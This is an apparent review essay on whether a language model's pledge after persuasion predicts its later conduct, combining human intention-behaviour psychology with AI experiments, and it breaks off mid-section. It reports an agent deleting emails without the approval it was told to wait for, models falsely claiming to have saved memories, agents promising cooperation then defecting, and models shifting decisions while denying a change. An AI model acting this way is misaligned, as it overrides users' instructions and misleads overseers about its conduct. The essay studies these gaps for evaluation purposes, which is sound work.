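# Whether a language model's recommitment after persuasion predicts its later behaviour

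## What a model's pledge is and how it could predict behaviour

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies also connect these models to email, files and other software so that they can carry out tasks, and a model set up this way is called an agent. In conversation, a user can persuade a model to promise something, such as to stop making a mistake or to cooperate with a partner it has been cheating. A recommitment, or pledge, is a model's statement, after persuasion or correction, that it now holds or is returning to a value, a rule or a course of action. Experiments can test whether a pledge predicts what the model does later, but few have followed a model from the argument through the pledge to its later behaviour.

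One such exchange took place in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), asked an agent, OpenClaw, to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. Yue told it several times to stop, and finally shut down its processes on the machine. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces their exchange afterwards. Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction. It replied that it did, and added, "And I violated it." It apologised, said it had written a hard rule into its memory (show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute) and ended with "It won't happen again", a promise that would be tested the next time Yue asked it to go through a full inbox.

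*Persuaded but Not Aligned* (2026) tested the same sequence in agents playing a version of the deception game Among Us. The experimenters gave the agents deceptive goals, presented them with a moral argument, and later observed their play. 69% of the agents said they accepted the argument, and 46% kept cooperating under neutral prompts after the pressure ended.

Users like Yue may take such a reply as a sign that the correction has worked. Companies that run agents can make the same inference on a larger scale, for example when they replace the model behind an agent and ask the new one whether it will follow company policy. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that check is in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. Evaluators also have a reason to care, because asking a model about itself takes far fewer resources than running a battery of behavioural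 tests. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined when the answers can replace the tests.

### How a model comes to read its own promise

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each word of a reply depends on the words before it. When the user answers, the software runs the model on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to "working memory". The window holds up to a million tokens in the company's newer models.

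The interface that developers use is stateless by default, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request and nothing else carries over between replies. The developer can also write the earlier "assistant" messages by hand, and so can insert a promise the model never made or remove a real one before the model acts. Such edits can help show whether the words of a pledge themselves affect the model's later behaviour.

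Most deployed models also receive a system prompt, which is text the operator adds to the context window to set the model's role and rules. Kang and colleagues, for example, put a description of a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" before their tasks, with the principle that rules are non-negotiable. A persona is a character or role like this one, which the model speaks and acts as. Both prompts and training can set a persona.

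Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine the probability of each token, and the change applies in every later conversation. Prompting changes only the text the model processes. In-context persuasion, which means changing what a model says or does solely through text in the conversation, is a kind of prompting. A user may argue with a model for an hour until it fervently states new principles, but its weights will be unchanged. If the user then opens a fresh session (a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one), the model starts with the same weights, and neither the argument nor the pledge is in its context window.

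The Claude app has a memory feature that saves topics from a user's chats and carries them into new ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists it as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Someone who gets a promise from the model in one chat and tests it in another may therefore not be testing a fresh session, unless they have paused the memory first.

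### Routes from a pledge to later conduct

A pledge can affect later behaviour most directly by remaining in the model's context window. If the words "I will ask first" are still in the text that the model reads when it has to choose, they can make asking more probable, much as an instruction from the user would. Kocielnik and colleagues call this within-session context priming. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) includes two trials which show that this is only a tendency. Agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version, a lone defector took a penalty of 0 and the other player took 10; each player took 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. The experimenters told both agents how the previous round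 had ended, let each send an apology of up to 30 words, showed each the other's message, and asked for the next move. In both trials, the model in the role of the player who had just exploited a partner still had its own message in context when it moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it would choose the cooperative option next round, and did. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed that both players coordinate on cooperation, then defected against a partner who cooperated.

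A pledge can also match later behaviour without influencing it, because both can have the same cause. Suppose training has given a model a stable disposition to be careful with other people's data. That disposition leads the model to promise care when asked and to take care when the occasion arises, and the model would take the same care if it had never made the promise. Kocielnik and colleagues, who compared models' answers with their conduct both within one conversation and across separate ones, call this common-cause coupling. If every run of a model shares the disposition equally, every run will pledge and every run will behave carefully, so someone who already knows that model's record learns nothing from a single pledge. The pledge helps that person predict a run's behaviour only if runs that pledge are more likely to be careful than runs that don't.

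The third route is a stored note, the one Yue's agent took. The agent edited a memory file, and text in that file outlasts the conversation, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* points out. The note can then prime the model again in each new session. For that to work, the model has to save the note, the software has to load it, and the model has to act on it, and any of these steps can fail. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave four small open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters a memory tool and a set of follow-up requests. In 10.4% of replies, the model said it had saved a preference when it had not called the tool. Without a memory tool, the system has no way to carry out a promise such as "I'll remember that next time". Even when the software loads a note, the model may not act on it. In its guide to Claude Code, a programming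 agent that keeps notes on users' corrections, Anthropic warns that the model treats these notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a separate blocking mechanism for actions that must never happen.

A model's pledge may also have no link to its later behaviour. The model may apologise after a complaint, or promise when asked to, because that is the usual reply. Mistral Large 3's behaviour fits this reading. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' trials without any earlier history, it apologised every time after the other player had exploited it, though it had done nothing to apologise for. Both agents apologised and then defected in all 30 of those trials.

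How a pledge could predict behaviour depends on how far apart the pledge and the test are. Over the next few turns, the pledge is still in the context window word for word, so priming and disposition can both affect what the model does. A match between pledge and behaviour is easiest to find at this stage, but it is also hardest to interpret because either or both could have produced it.

In a long or interrupted session, the pledge may be hundreds of pages back. Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window grows, an effect it calls context rot. When the window is nearly full, many systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so that work can continue. A pledge then survives only if the summary includes it. Yue's instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent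 "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

A fresh session doesn't include the earlier conversation, so that conversation can't prime the model to keep its pledge. If the model still behaves as it promised, the explanation must be a disposition it already had, a note about the pledge carried into the new session, or chance.

### What it means for a pledge to predict

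The figure that comes most readily to hand is the say-do gap, the share of cases in which a model states one course of action and takes another. If 100 runs contain a pledge and five of them break it, the gap is 5%. That describes how often pledges fail. It leaves open whether the pledge told anyone anything, because it takes no account of runs without one. Predictive lift does:

predictive lift = P(behaviour | pledge) − P(behaviour | no pledge)

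P(behaviour | pledge) is the share of runs with a pledge that later show the promised behaviour, and P(behaviour | no pledge) is the share of runs without a pledge that show it. The figures below are invented and cover three sets of 1,000 runs, each with a say-do gap of 5%.

| Invented case | Runs with a pledge | Behaved as promised | Runs without a pledge | Behaved that way anyway | Predictive lift |
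|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model always pledges | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 0 | no such runs | cannot be computed |
| Half the runs pledge, with no link to conduct | 500 | 475 (95%) | 500 | 475 (95%) | 0 points |
| Half the runs pledge, with a link to conduct | 500 | 475 (95%) | 500 | 275 (55%) | +40 points |

In the top row, the models keep 95% of their pledges, but the pledges give no evidence about whether a particular run will comply. Runs that will comply and runs that will break the rule are equally certain to pledge, so by Bayes' rule the pledge does not change the odds. An observer who thought compliance was 95% likely before asking for the pledge should think it equally likely afterwards.

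Kang and colleagues asked three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then, in the same conversation, they presented a workplace scenario that included a rule and pushed back on the model's choice. A separate model graded the opening commitment from 1 to 5, and every run scored 4 or 5. Under pressure, and with the company persona in place, GLM broke the rule in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. The difference between GLM and Gemma was statistically significant, yet an operator who only asked the models what they would do would have passed all three. The average grades (4.90 for GLM, 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.98 for Gemma) rank the models in the same order as their conduct, but a spread of 0.08 on a five-point scale, across three models, is too small to base a check on.

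Lift can be measured when a model pledges on some occasions and not on others. Ufeoshi and colleagues report cooperation with and without an apology, which is looser than a pledge, though many of the messages they print contained one. After its own one-sided defection, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of the trials in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it did not, a lift of 32 points. After both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated in 49% of trials with an apology and 94% without, a lift of −45 points, so an apology predicted less cooperation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest cooperation rates after an apology, at 96% and 99% following one-sided defection. However, they apologised nearly every time, so there is no comparison group for calculating lift, and they belong in the top row of the table.

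A positive lift is enough for forecasting, but it does not show that the pledge caused the later behaviour, because whatever led to the pledge may also have led to that behaviour. This problem applies to Claude's figures. In most trials the experimenters supplied an invented earlier round. After one-sided defection, Claude apologised about 70% of the time when both players had apologised in that round, and 23% of the time when only Claude had. A history of mutual courtesy could well encourage both the apology and the cooperation. To isolate the pledge's effect, an experimenter would have to decide at random which runs contain it, which is possible because the message history can be edited.

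The lift also depends on the comparison group. In a persuasion experiment, "no pledge" can mean runs in which the model received the argument and declined it, or runs in which nobody argued with it. Comparing runs in which the model accepted the argument with runs in which it declined shows what acceptance predicts about later behaviour. A comparison with runs that had no argument also includes the effect of the argument itself, which may change behaviour whether or not the model says so. The lift should be reported with the period it covers, because a lift of 40 points over the next few turns is compatible with a lift of zero in a fresh session.

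## What studies of people show about intentions and actions

Psychologists have compared people's words with their actions for about ninety years, and researchers who study language models have borrowed many of their methods. Early studies found that words predicted actions poorly. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was common. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and auto-camps, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 proprietors who replied, 92% said they would not.

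Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, point out that the person who answered the letter may not have served the couple, and that staff may have treated the couple differently because a white man was with them. Also, because almost every establishment served the couple, no set of answers could have separated those that would serve them from those that would not.

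LaPiere may also have meant something different from what readers usually take from his study. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that he aimed to warn researchers against treating a questionnaire answer as a person's true tendency to act. He wrote that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*). That description also fits a model's answer when someone asks how it would handle a conflict it has not yet faced.

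Other researchers found similar gaps when they asked people what they would do before observing what they did. Linn asked white women whether they would pose with a black man for a photograph that would circulate widely, and later asked them to consent to one, supposedly for a racial integration programme. Kruglanski and colleagues report that 59% of the women showed a discrepancy between their earlier answer and their decision. The discrepancy was largest among those who had expressed more positive attitudes.

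In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies comparing people's attitudes with their behaviour. Most reported a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures are unrelated. A few correlations reached 0.60, but most were low and some were close to zero. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behaviour than closely related to it.

### Matching the question to the act

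Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, replied that many of these studies had compared answers and actions that were not about the same thing. Any act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. A person might recycle (action) glass (target) at home (context) every week (time). A question can specify all four or leave some open. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes and behaviour were strongly related only when they corresponded closely in at least the target and the action. LaPiere's letter had asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff had dealt with one couple.

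A study by Davidson and Jaccard, described by Frymier and Nadler, shows how much the wording of a question about attitudes affects how well the answers predict behaviour. The study asked 244 women about birth control and recorded who used the pill over the next two years. Attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of 0.08 with pill use, compared with 0.32 for attitudes to the pill and 0.53 for attitudes to using it. Adding the two-year period to the question raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.57. General attitudes can still predict a person's record across many related acts. Someone who cares about the environment will probably do several things for it, but nobody can tell from that attitude alone whether they will recycle glass.

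A model's pledge can be as vague as the first of Davidson and Jaccard's questions. "I'll be more careful" specifies neither a target nor an action, so one trial with one inbox is a poor test of it. "I will show you the plan before I delete anything from this inbox" specifies both. A finding that a pledge failed to predict behaviour means much more when the pledge and the test covered the same act.

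### The theory of planned behaviour

Ajzen went on to develop the theory of planned behaviour, which researchers have since applied to language models as well. It places intention, a person's decision to act, immediately before behaviour. Intention in turn depends on the person's attitude to the act, on the subjective norm (how much social pressure the person perceives) and on perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult the person expects the act to be). Each of these rests on more specific beliefs. For attitudes, the theory combines them like this:

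attitude ∝ Σ (strength of the belief that the act leads to outcome *i* × value the person gives outcome *i*)

Someone who is sure that running improves sleep and badly wants to sleep better will have a more favourable attitude to running than someone who doubts the link or already sleeps well. Perceived control also affects behaviour directly. If two people are equally determined to learn to ski, the more confident one is more likely to persevere.

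*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 185 independent tests of the theory. The correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.47 across the 48 tests that reported it, so intention accounted for about 22% of the variation in behaviour (0.47 squared). Intention and perceived control together accounted for 27%.

Those averages depend partly on who reported the behaviour. Intention and perceived control together accounted for 31% of the variation in behaviour when people reported their own, and 20% when researchers observed it or took it from records. Armitage and Conner also describe a study of tax evasion in which attitudes correlated with what taxpayers said they had done but not with official documents. A model's own report that it did what it said it would do is likewise weaker evidence than a log of its actions.

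More recent estimates are similar. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behaviour. Past behaviour may explain some of this, because people who already exercise are likely both to intend to exercise and to do it. In the 239 studies that allowed Conner and Norman to account for past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22. Intentions still helped predict what people would do, but considerably less than the raw correlation implies.

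An average correlation also does not show that, in studies of health behaviours, refusals predicted behaviour far more reliably than promises did. In a 2002 review, Paschal Sheeran found that a median of 93% of people who did not intend to act did not act, while about half of those who intended to act never did. A National Cancer Institute guide to measuring intentions attributes part of this to social desirability, since people tend to give the answer that reflects well on them. About 50% of people who intended to act did so, compared with 7% of those who did not intend to. The difference of roughly 43 points is only approximate because the figures are medians from many different studies. Kang and colleagues' models all promised to follow the rules, so there were no refusals to study.

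### When persuasion changes an intention

Most of this research concerns intentions that people already had. A persuaded model's pledge is more like an intention that someone has just changed, which psychologists took much longer to study. In September 1963, Leon Festinger told the American Psychological Association in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* that only a few studies had examined whether changing people's attitudes changed their behaviour, and that the results somewhat contradicted what most people expected.

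The standard estimate of how much changing people's intentions changes their behaviour comes from *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006). Webb and Sheeran found 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, produced significantly stronger intentions in the treatment group, and then measured behaviour. They compared the groups using d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. The treatments changed intentions by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by a d of 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

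Webb and Sheeran selected experiments in which intentions had changed, so 0.36 estimates how much behaviour changes after successful persuasion, not the average effect of trying to persuade people. They also examined 15 experiments in which the treatment had barely moved intentions (d = 0.07), and behaviour changed in those too (d = 0.20). Some treatments evidently work in other ways, such as making people more confident that they can do something. Still, across the experiments, larger changes in intention went with larger changes in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.57.

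Conner and Norman summarise later reviews, which mostly find that behaviour changes less than intentions do. In 25 experiments on diet and physical activity, McDermott and colleagues found effects of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour. In 11 experiments on physical activity alone, Rhodes and Dickau found much weaker effects of 0.45 on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour.

The changes can last for months. Norman and colleagues randomly chose which students in a group about to start university would receive messages against binge drinking. The students began their studies about a month later. Those who had received the messages had weaker intentions to binge, and over their first six months at university they reported drinking less alcohol and bingeing less often. The experiment covers nearly the full sequence from argument to intention to later behaviour, although it relied on the students'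 own reports of their drinking.

Webb and Sheeran found that the effect on behaviour was smaller when more than 11.5 weeks passed before the follow-up. It was also smaller when people had little control over the behaviour, and when they often performed it in the same setting, so that habit could take over. The effect was smaller for health risks such as smoking, which people often take in company, than for healthy activities. For example, a student may sincerely decide to drink less but then drink with friends in a bar. In a model, a strong tendency from training might act like habit, and pressure from a user might act like the friends' influence, but the human experiments cannot show whether either comparison holds.

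### Why some changes last longer than others

An intention can guide behaviour only if the person still has it when it is time to act. Conner and Godin found that intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones. Other qualities of an intention seem to matter largely because they make it more stable. For example, Sheeran and Abraham found that stability fully explained why people who were certain of their intentions were more likely to act on them.

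Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model offers an explanation of why some attitude changes last. In the model, a person can change an attitude by thinking carefully about the arguments or by relying on a surface cue, such as the speaker's attractiveness, expertise or number of points. Careful thought connects the new attitude to other things the person knows and gives them reasons to recall when someone argues back. An attitude based on a cue has little to support it once the cue is gone. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that attitudes changed by careful thought would last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more reliably than those changed by cues.

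There is good evidence, reported by Conner and Norman, that strong arguments change attitudes more than weak ones do, particularly when people consider them carefully. It is less certain that carefully considered attitudes predict behaviour better. Some researchers have found that they do, but a study of protective behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic tested eight features of attitudes and found that the amount of thought behind them made no significant difference. How important the issue was to people mattered more.

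People can forget to act on even a durable intention. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a five-second delay. When their attention was divided, 24% forgot.

### Public commitments and if-then plans

People often try to get someone to keep a promise by having them say it aloud or agree to a small first step. In the classic experiment, reported in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked them to answer a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they made a much larger request, to let five or six men spend two hours in the woman's home cataloguing her household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large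 request.

Freedman and Fraser also had a group of women who agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them. In that group, 33% accepted the large request. Each group had 36 women, so this was only four more acceptances than in the group that had received no earlier call, and the difference could easily be chance. Carrying out the small request seems to have made more difference than agreeing to it. The experiment measured only whether the women agreed to the visit, because the men never came.

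*Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013), by Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues, pooled experiments in which people committed themselves to environmentally friendly behaviour. These people changed what they did more than control groups did, in both the short and the long term. But announcing an intention can also backfire. Sheeran and Webb describe work by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues on intentions that serve an identity, such as that of a committed student. If other people notice the intention, the person may feel that the identity is already secure and do less to earn it. The evidence for making progress public is more favourable. In a meta-analysis of 138 treatments, getting people to monitor their progress more often had an effect of d = 0.40 on behaviour, and the treatments worked better when people recorded their progress or reported it in front of others.

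Gollwitzer's best-known contribution is the if-then plan, or implementation intention, in which a person decides in advance how to respond to a particular occasion or obstacle, such as "If I finish breakfast, then I will take my tablet." Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 studies and found that people who made such plans did better than people who had only formed an intention (d = 0.65). Sheeran and Webb explain that the plan makes the chosen occasion easier to notice and links it so firmly to the response that the person needs little deliberation.

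A model's pledge can take the same form, for instance "If a task involves deleting email, then I will ask first." This wording could help while the sentence is still in the context window, since it describes the situation in which it applies. But Sheeran and Webb explain the effect in people by an association in memory, and a sentence in a chat does not create such an association in a model's weights.

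### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The correlations between intention and behaviour in humans mostly come from comparing different people. People who intend to exercise also differ from those who don't in their habits, health and circumstances. Repeated runs of one model share the same weights, so a correlation of 0.47 across people can't be used to estimate how well a pledge predicts differences in behaviour between those runs. It would be a closer guide to a comparison of many different models.

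People also remember earlier occasions. The students in Norman and colleagues' experiment could recall the messages, or at least their own change of mind, months later in a bar. A model in a new session has no such memory unless it is given a saved note.

A person who breaks a promise may have to face the people who heard it, whereas when a model does so, the damage to reputation falls mainly on its developer, which can lose customers. Many people also feel uncomfortable when their actions contradict what they have said, and Conner and Norman report that people who expect to regret inaction are more likely to follow through on their intentions. A model can write that it would regret breaking its word, but whether or not it has anything like regret, a new session contains no earlier promise for its behaviour to contradict.

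## Experiments that persuade a model and then watch what it does

The binge-drinking experiment relied on students' reports of their own behaviour, and researchers could not repeat a student's first term under different conditions. With a language model, experimenters can log every action an agent takes and run the same model with and without the argument. *Persuaded but Not Aligned* used this control to run a relapse test, which removes the persuasive pressure and checks whether the changed behaviour lasts.

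### Moral arguments in a game of deception

These agents played Among Us. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most players are crewmates, who have to complete simple tasks around a map, and a few are impostors, who try to eliminate the crewmates without being detected. Players act privately for a while, then meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. In that study's text version of the game, the agents write out their movements, actions and suspicions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso explain in *Among Us* that most earlier tests of deception checked whether an agent made a false statement or a single prompted choice, whereas an impostor in this game doesn't have to be asked to lie, because lying helps it win.

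In the relapse test, many agents began to cooperate soon after the moral argument, and the neutral prompts that followed gave no guidance on how to play. Acceptance (69%) was 23 points higher than lasting cooperation (46%). The human experiments found a gap in the same direction, with behaviour changing less than intentions.

Those two totals don't determine the predictive lift, which also depends on how many agents both accepted the argument and cooperated. The table shows four possibilities for 100 agents. Only the totals of 69 and 46 come from the experiment, and the other numbers are calculated.

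| Assumption | Cooperated after accepting | Cooperated after declining | Predictive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent that cooperated had accepted | 46 of 69 (67%) | 0 of 31 (0%) | +67 points |
| Two of the agents that cooperated had declined | 44 of 69 (64%) | 2 of 31 (6%) | +57 points |
| Acceptance had no link to conduct | 31.7 of 69 (46%) | 14.3 of 31 (46%) | 0 points |
| Every agent that declined went on to cooperate | 15 of 69 (22%) | 31 of 31 (100%) | −78 points |

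*Persuaded but Not Aligned* offers a clue about which row is closest. It describes the gap between agents' words and their lasting behaviour as strongly asymmetric, with mismatches "almost exclusively" due to superficial compliance. If acceptance had no link to conduct, about 37 agents in 100 would accept and then stop cooperating, and about 14 would decline and then cooperate. More than a quarter of the mismatches would then be agents that declined but cooperated, which is hard to reconcile with "almost exclusively". The top two rows fit much better. If they are right, an agent that accepted the argument kept to it about two times in three, and one that declined hardly ever cooperated, so acceptance was a useful signal even though it was often wrong.

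A lift of that size could still come from differences between models, since the experimenters found that some models were easier to persuade than others. In an extreme case, 69 of the agents might run on models that accept any moral argument and then cooperate two times in three, while the other 31 run on models that never accept and never cooperate. The pooled lift would be 67 points, but for an observer who already knew which model an agent ran on, the agent's acceptance would not help predict whether it cooperated. An operator who uses only one model therefore needs the lift for that model.

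The 46% also needs to be compared with the cooperation rate among agents that started with the same deceptive goals and heard no argument. Some of those agents might have cooperated under neutral prompts anyway, and only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to persuasion. If the argument and the agent's reply were still in the context window during the neutral prompts, they could have primed some of the lasting cooperation, and a fresh session might show less. If the original instruction to deceive was also there, some agents may have relapsed because they went back to following it once nobody was arguing against it.

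The experimenters also tried persuading agents towards harmful conduct. In those trials, an agent's verbal agreement accurately reflected how far the bad behaviour would later spread, whereas agreement to behave well had overstated how long the good behaviour would last.

Two explanations seem plausible. One is that developers train models to agree with moral appeals, so agreeing with one may be little more than the usual reply. Agreeing to deceive goes against that training, so it is more informative. Refusals were likewise more informative than promises in the human studies of health behaviour. The other explanation is that the game rewards an impostor for deceiving, so an agent persuaded to deceive has a reason to continue after the argument ends, whereas an agent persuaded to be honest has to keep giving up an advantage. Running the same test in a game that rewards cooperation would help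 to separate the two explanations. Until someone does, it is safer to believe an agent that accepts a harmful argument, and to check whether an agent that accepts a good one acts on it.

### Comparing changed answers with changed decisions

Other experimenters have measured both what a model says and what it decides, before and after persuasion. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) compared a model's choices in morally ambiguous scenarios before and after another model tried to influence them. Jiayi Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a larger project of this kind in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). Geng's team asked a model what it thought and gave it something to decide, had it take part in a long interaction or read a large amount of text, and then repeated both measurements.

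In some tests, the model discussed moral dilemmas or questionable requests with another model for ten rounds. In the persuasion tests, the team told a model to argue by one of five methods: information, shared values, social norms, empathy, or the support of admired leaders. In the remaining tests, the model read political books and speeches, or researched them online, without anyone trying to persuade it. The team then checked whether its political positions had changed.

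Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position in as many as 72.7% of cases and its decision in 43.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 27.2% and 37.8%. The models differed much more in stated positions than in decisions, so stated positions alone would have exaggerated how much steadier Claude was. Claude's stated positions moved less partly because it often refused the questionable requests, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that the request was harmful.

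The percentages are overall totals, so they don't show whether the decision changed in the same cases as the stated position. If both figures for GPT-5 cover the same set of cases, its decision might have changed in 60% of the cases where its stated position changed and in none of the others, or in 22% of the cases where its stated position changed and in all of the others. The lift could therefore be anywhere from −78 to +60 points. Claude's totals do show that it changed its decision without changing its stated position in at least about 11% of cases, which a monitor that watches for announced changes of mind would have missed.

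Geng's team has described the link between words and decisions in different ways. When it published the results in November 2025, it wrote that changes in tool use aligned with changes in stated belief, and that such shifts would probably show up in agents' behaviour. In AIhub, Geng stresses that words and decisions can diverge, and that an agent can deny any change in its position while making different choices. The figures are consistent with both descriptions, because stated belief and behaviour can shift in the same direction overall without matching in many individual cases.

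Some of the gap between the two percentages may come from comparing two kinds of answer, because the decision was a written plan for an imagined case, which is closer to an intention than to an action. One dilemma concerned street artists who had a permit to assemble but were still waiting for permits for amplified sound and projections. The team got the stated position by asking the model to choose between letting the show go ahead and enforcing the permit rules, and got the decision by telling it to imagine being the city official in charge and asking what it would do. A second model then classified the reply under one of the two options. In the example the team prints, the reply approves the performance with a sound limit, daytime hours, a capped area, volunteer marshals and a plan for cutting the power in stages. The second model scored this as support for the artists, although it reads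 more like a compromise.

The political tests had the model use software tools, which is closer to what an agent does at work. In one, the model staffed a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. It denied a French business traveller who had no documents, and the judge recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official with liberal views on immigration might well turn away someone without papers, so a single choice like this is weak evidence of a political position.

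Some choices will also differ between runs whatever the model has read. GPT-5 changed 12.8% of its tool choices after reading Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the same share after the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. Two such different books are unlikely to have the same effect, so ordinary variation between runs is a more likely cause. Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way. After reading Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*, it changed 27.5% of its stated positions and 70.3% of its tool choices. The AIhub article opens by saying that Grok 4 was "trained" on such material, but the model only read it in the context window.

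To find out which parts of a text were responsible, the team blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political topic and tested the models again. Grok 4's positions shifted in 86.7% of the conservative-text cases with ten sentences blanked out, and in 90% with 200 blanked out. The influence seems to have come from the text as a whole. Deleting a pledge from the message history may therefore not isolate its effect, because the argument that led to the pledge would still be there and could push the model in the same direction. A clean test would have to compare histories that contain the same argument and differ only in how the model replied.

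In the discussions, the models' decisions tended to change later than what they said. A test that stops as soon as the model agrees could therefore miss a change in behaviour that is still developing, or record a pledge as broken when the model would have kept it a few rounds later. Geng's team measured everything immediately after the interaction, so its results cover how persuasion changed the models' answers and decisions, but not whether those changes lasted once the pressure ended.

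### Adding a commitment and a delay

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, added both missing pieces, something like a pledge and a gap before the final test. They asked each of three small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) for its stance on a disputed question, such as whether to limit the risk to human life on the first missions to settle Mars. Another model then wrote one sentence arguing for the opposite stance. Depending on the run, the sentence used logic, an authority, evidence, urgency, or anchoring (opening with a demanding goal so that a milder one seems reasonable).

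In the next step, which the experimenters call commitment reinforcement, the agent had to say whether it agreed with the new stance, restate it in its own words, and name one concrete consideration it would apply if the topic came up again. The last request resembles the if-then plans that help people act on their intentions. The experimenters then asked for the agent's stance again, asked it eight unrelated general-knowledge questions as distractors, and asked for its stance a final time. They counted a new stance as persisting if the agent still held it at the end, and as faded if the agent had gone back to its original answer.

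| Model | No persuasion: persisted | No persuasion: faded | Most effective tactic: persisted | Most effective tactic: faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 51.5% | 28.6% | 69.4% (authority) | 20.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.7% | 5.6% | 45.9% (evidence) | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 0.5% | 80.6% (evidence) | 0.0% |

The 69.4% figure for GPT-4.1-nano overstates the lasting effect of persuasion, because more than half of the runs without any persuasion also ended with a new and stable stance. The authority tactic added only about 18 points. For Mistral, the best tactic added 13. Llama changed its stance most often when nobody had tried to persuade it, and every tactic reduced the share of lasting changes, by between 6 and 21 points.

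Random answers can't explain the baseline either. A model that chose between two stances at random would change sides about half the time between the first and second question, yet GPT-4.1-nano did so in 80% of runs and Llama in 87%. Something in the procedure must have made them switch, perhaps the order or wording of the options. The commitment questions may also have contributed, because the experimenters asked them even when agents had received a neutral message instead of a persuasive one. Asking a small model whether it agrees with a stance may be enough to make it agree.

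The same problem would affect any test of a recommitment. If a model often changes its answer between two askings, many of the changes that follow an argument would have happened without it, and an experimenter without a control group that hears no argument will attribute them all to persuasion. GPT-4.1-nano's persuaded stances seem to have been somewhat firmer than its unprompted changes. It kept its new answer after the distractors in 77% of the runs in which it had changed its answer after an appeal to authority, compared with 64% of those in which it had changed without persuasion.

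The experiment can't show what the commitment step contributed, because agents had to commit after both the persuasive message and the neutral one. Adding a group that heard the argument but didn't have to commit would have directly tested whether stating a new position helps make it last. The delay was also short, at eight questions, and the agent's restatement was still in the conversation when it answered the final question.

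### From a changed stance to an unrelated task

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether a changed stance affected the agent's later work. After the persuasion, they gave agents either a hard programming problem, where the agents revised their code until it passed its tests, or a web research task that ended in a written report. They logged how long the agents worked, how often they rewrote their code, what they searched for and which sites they visited.

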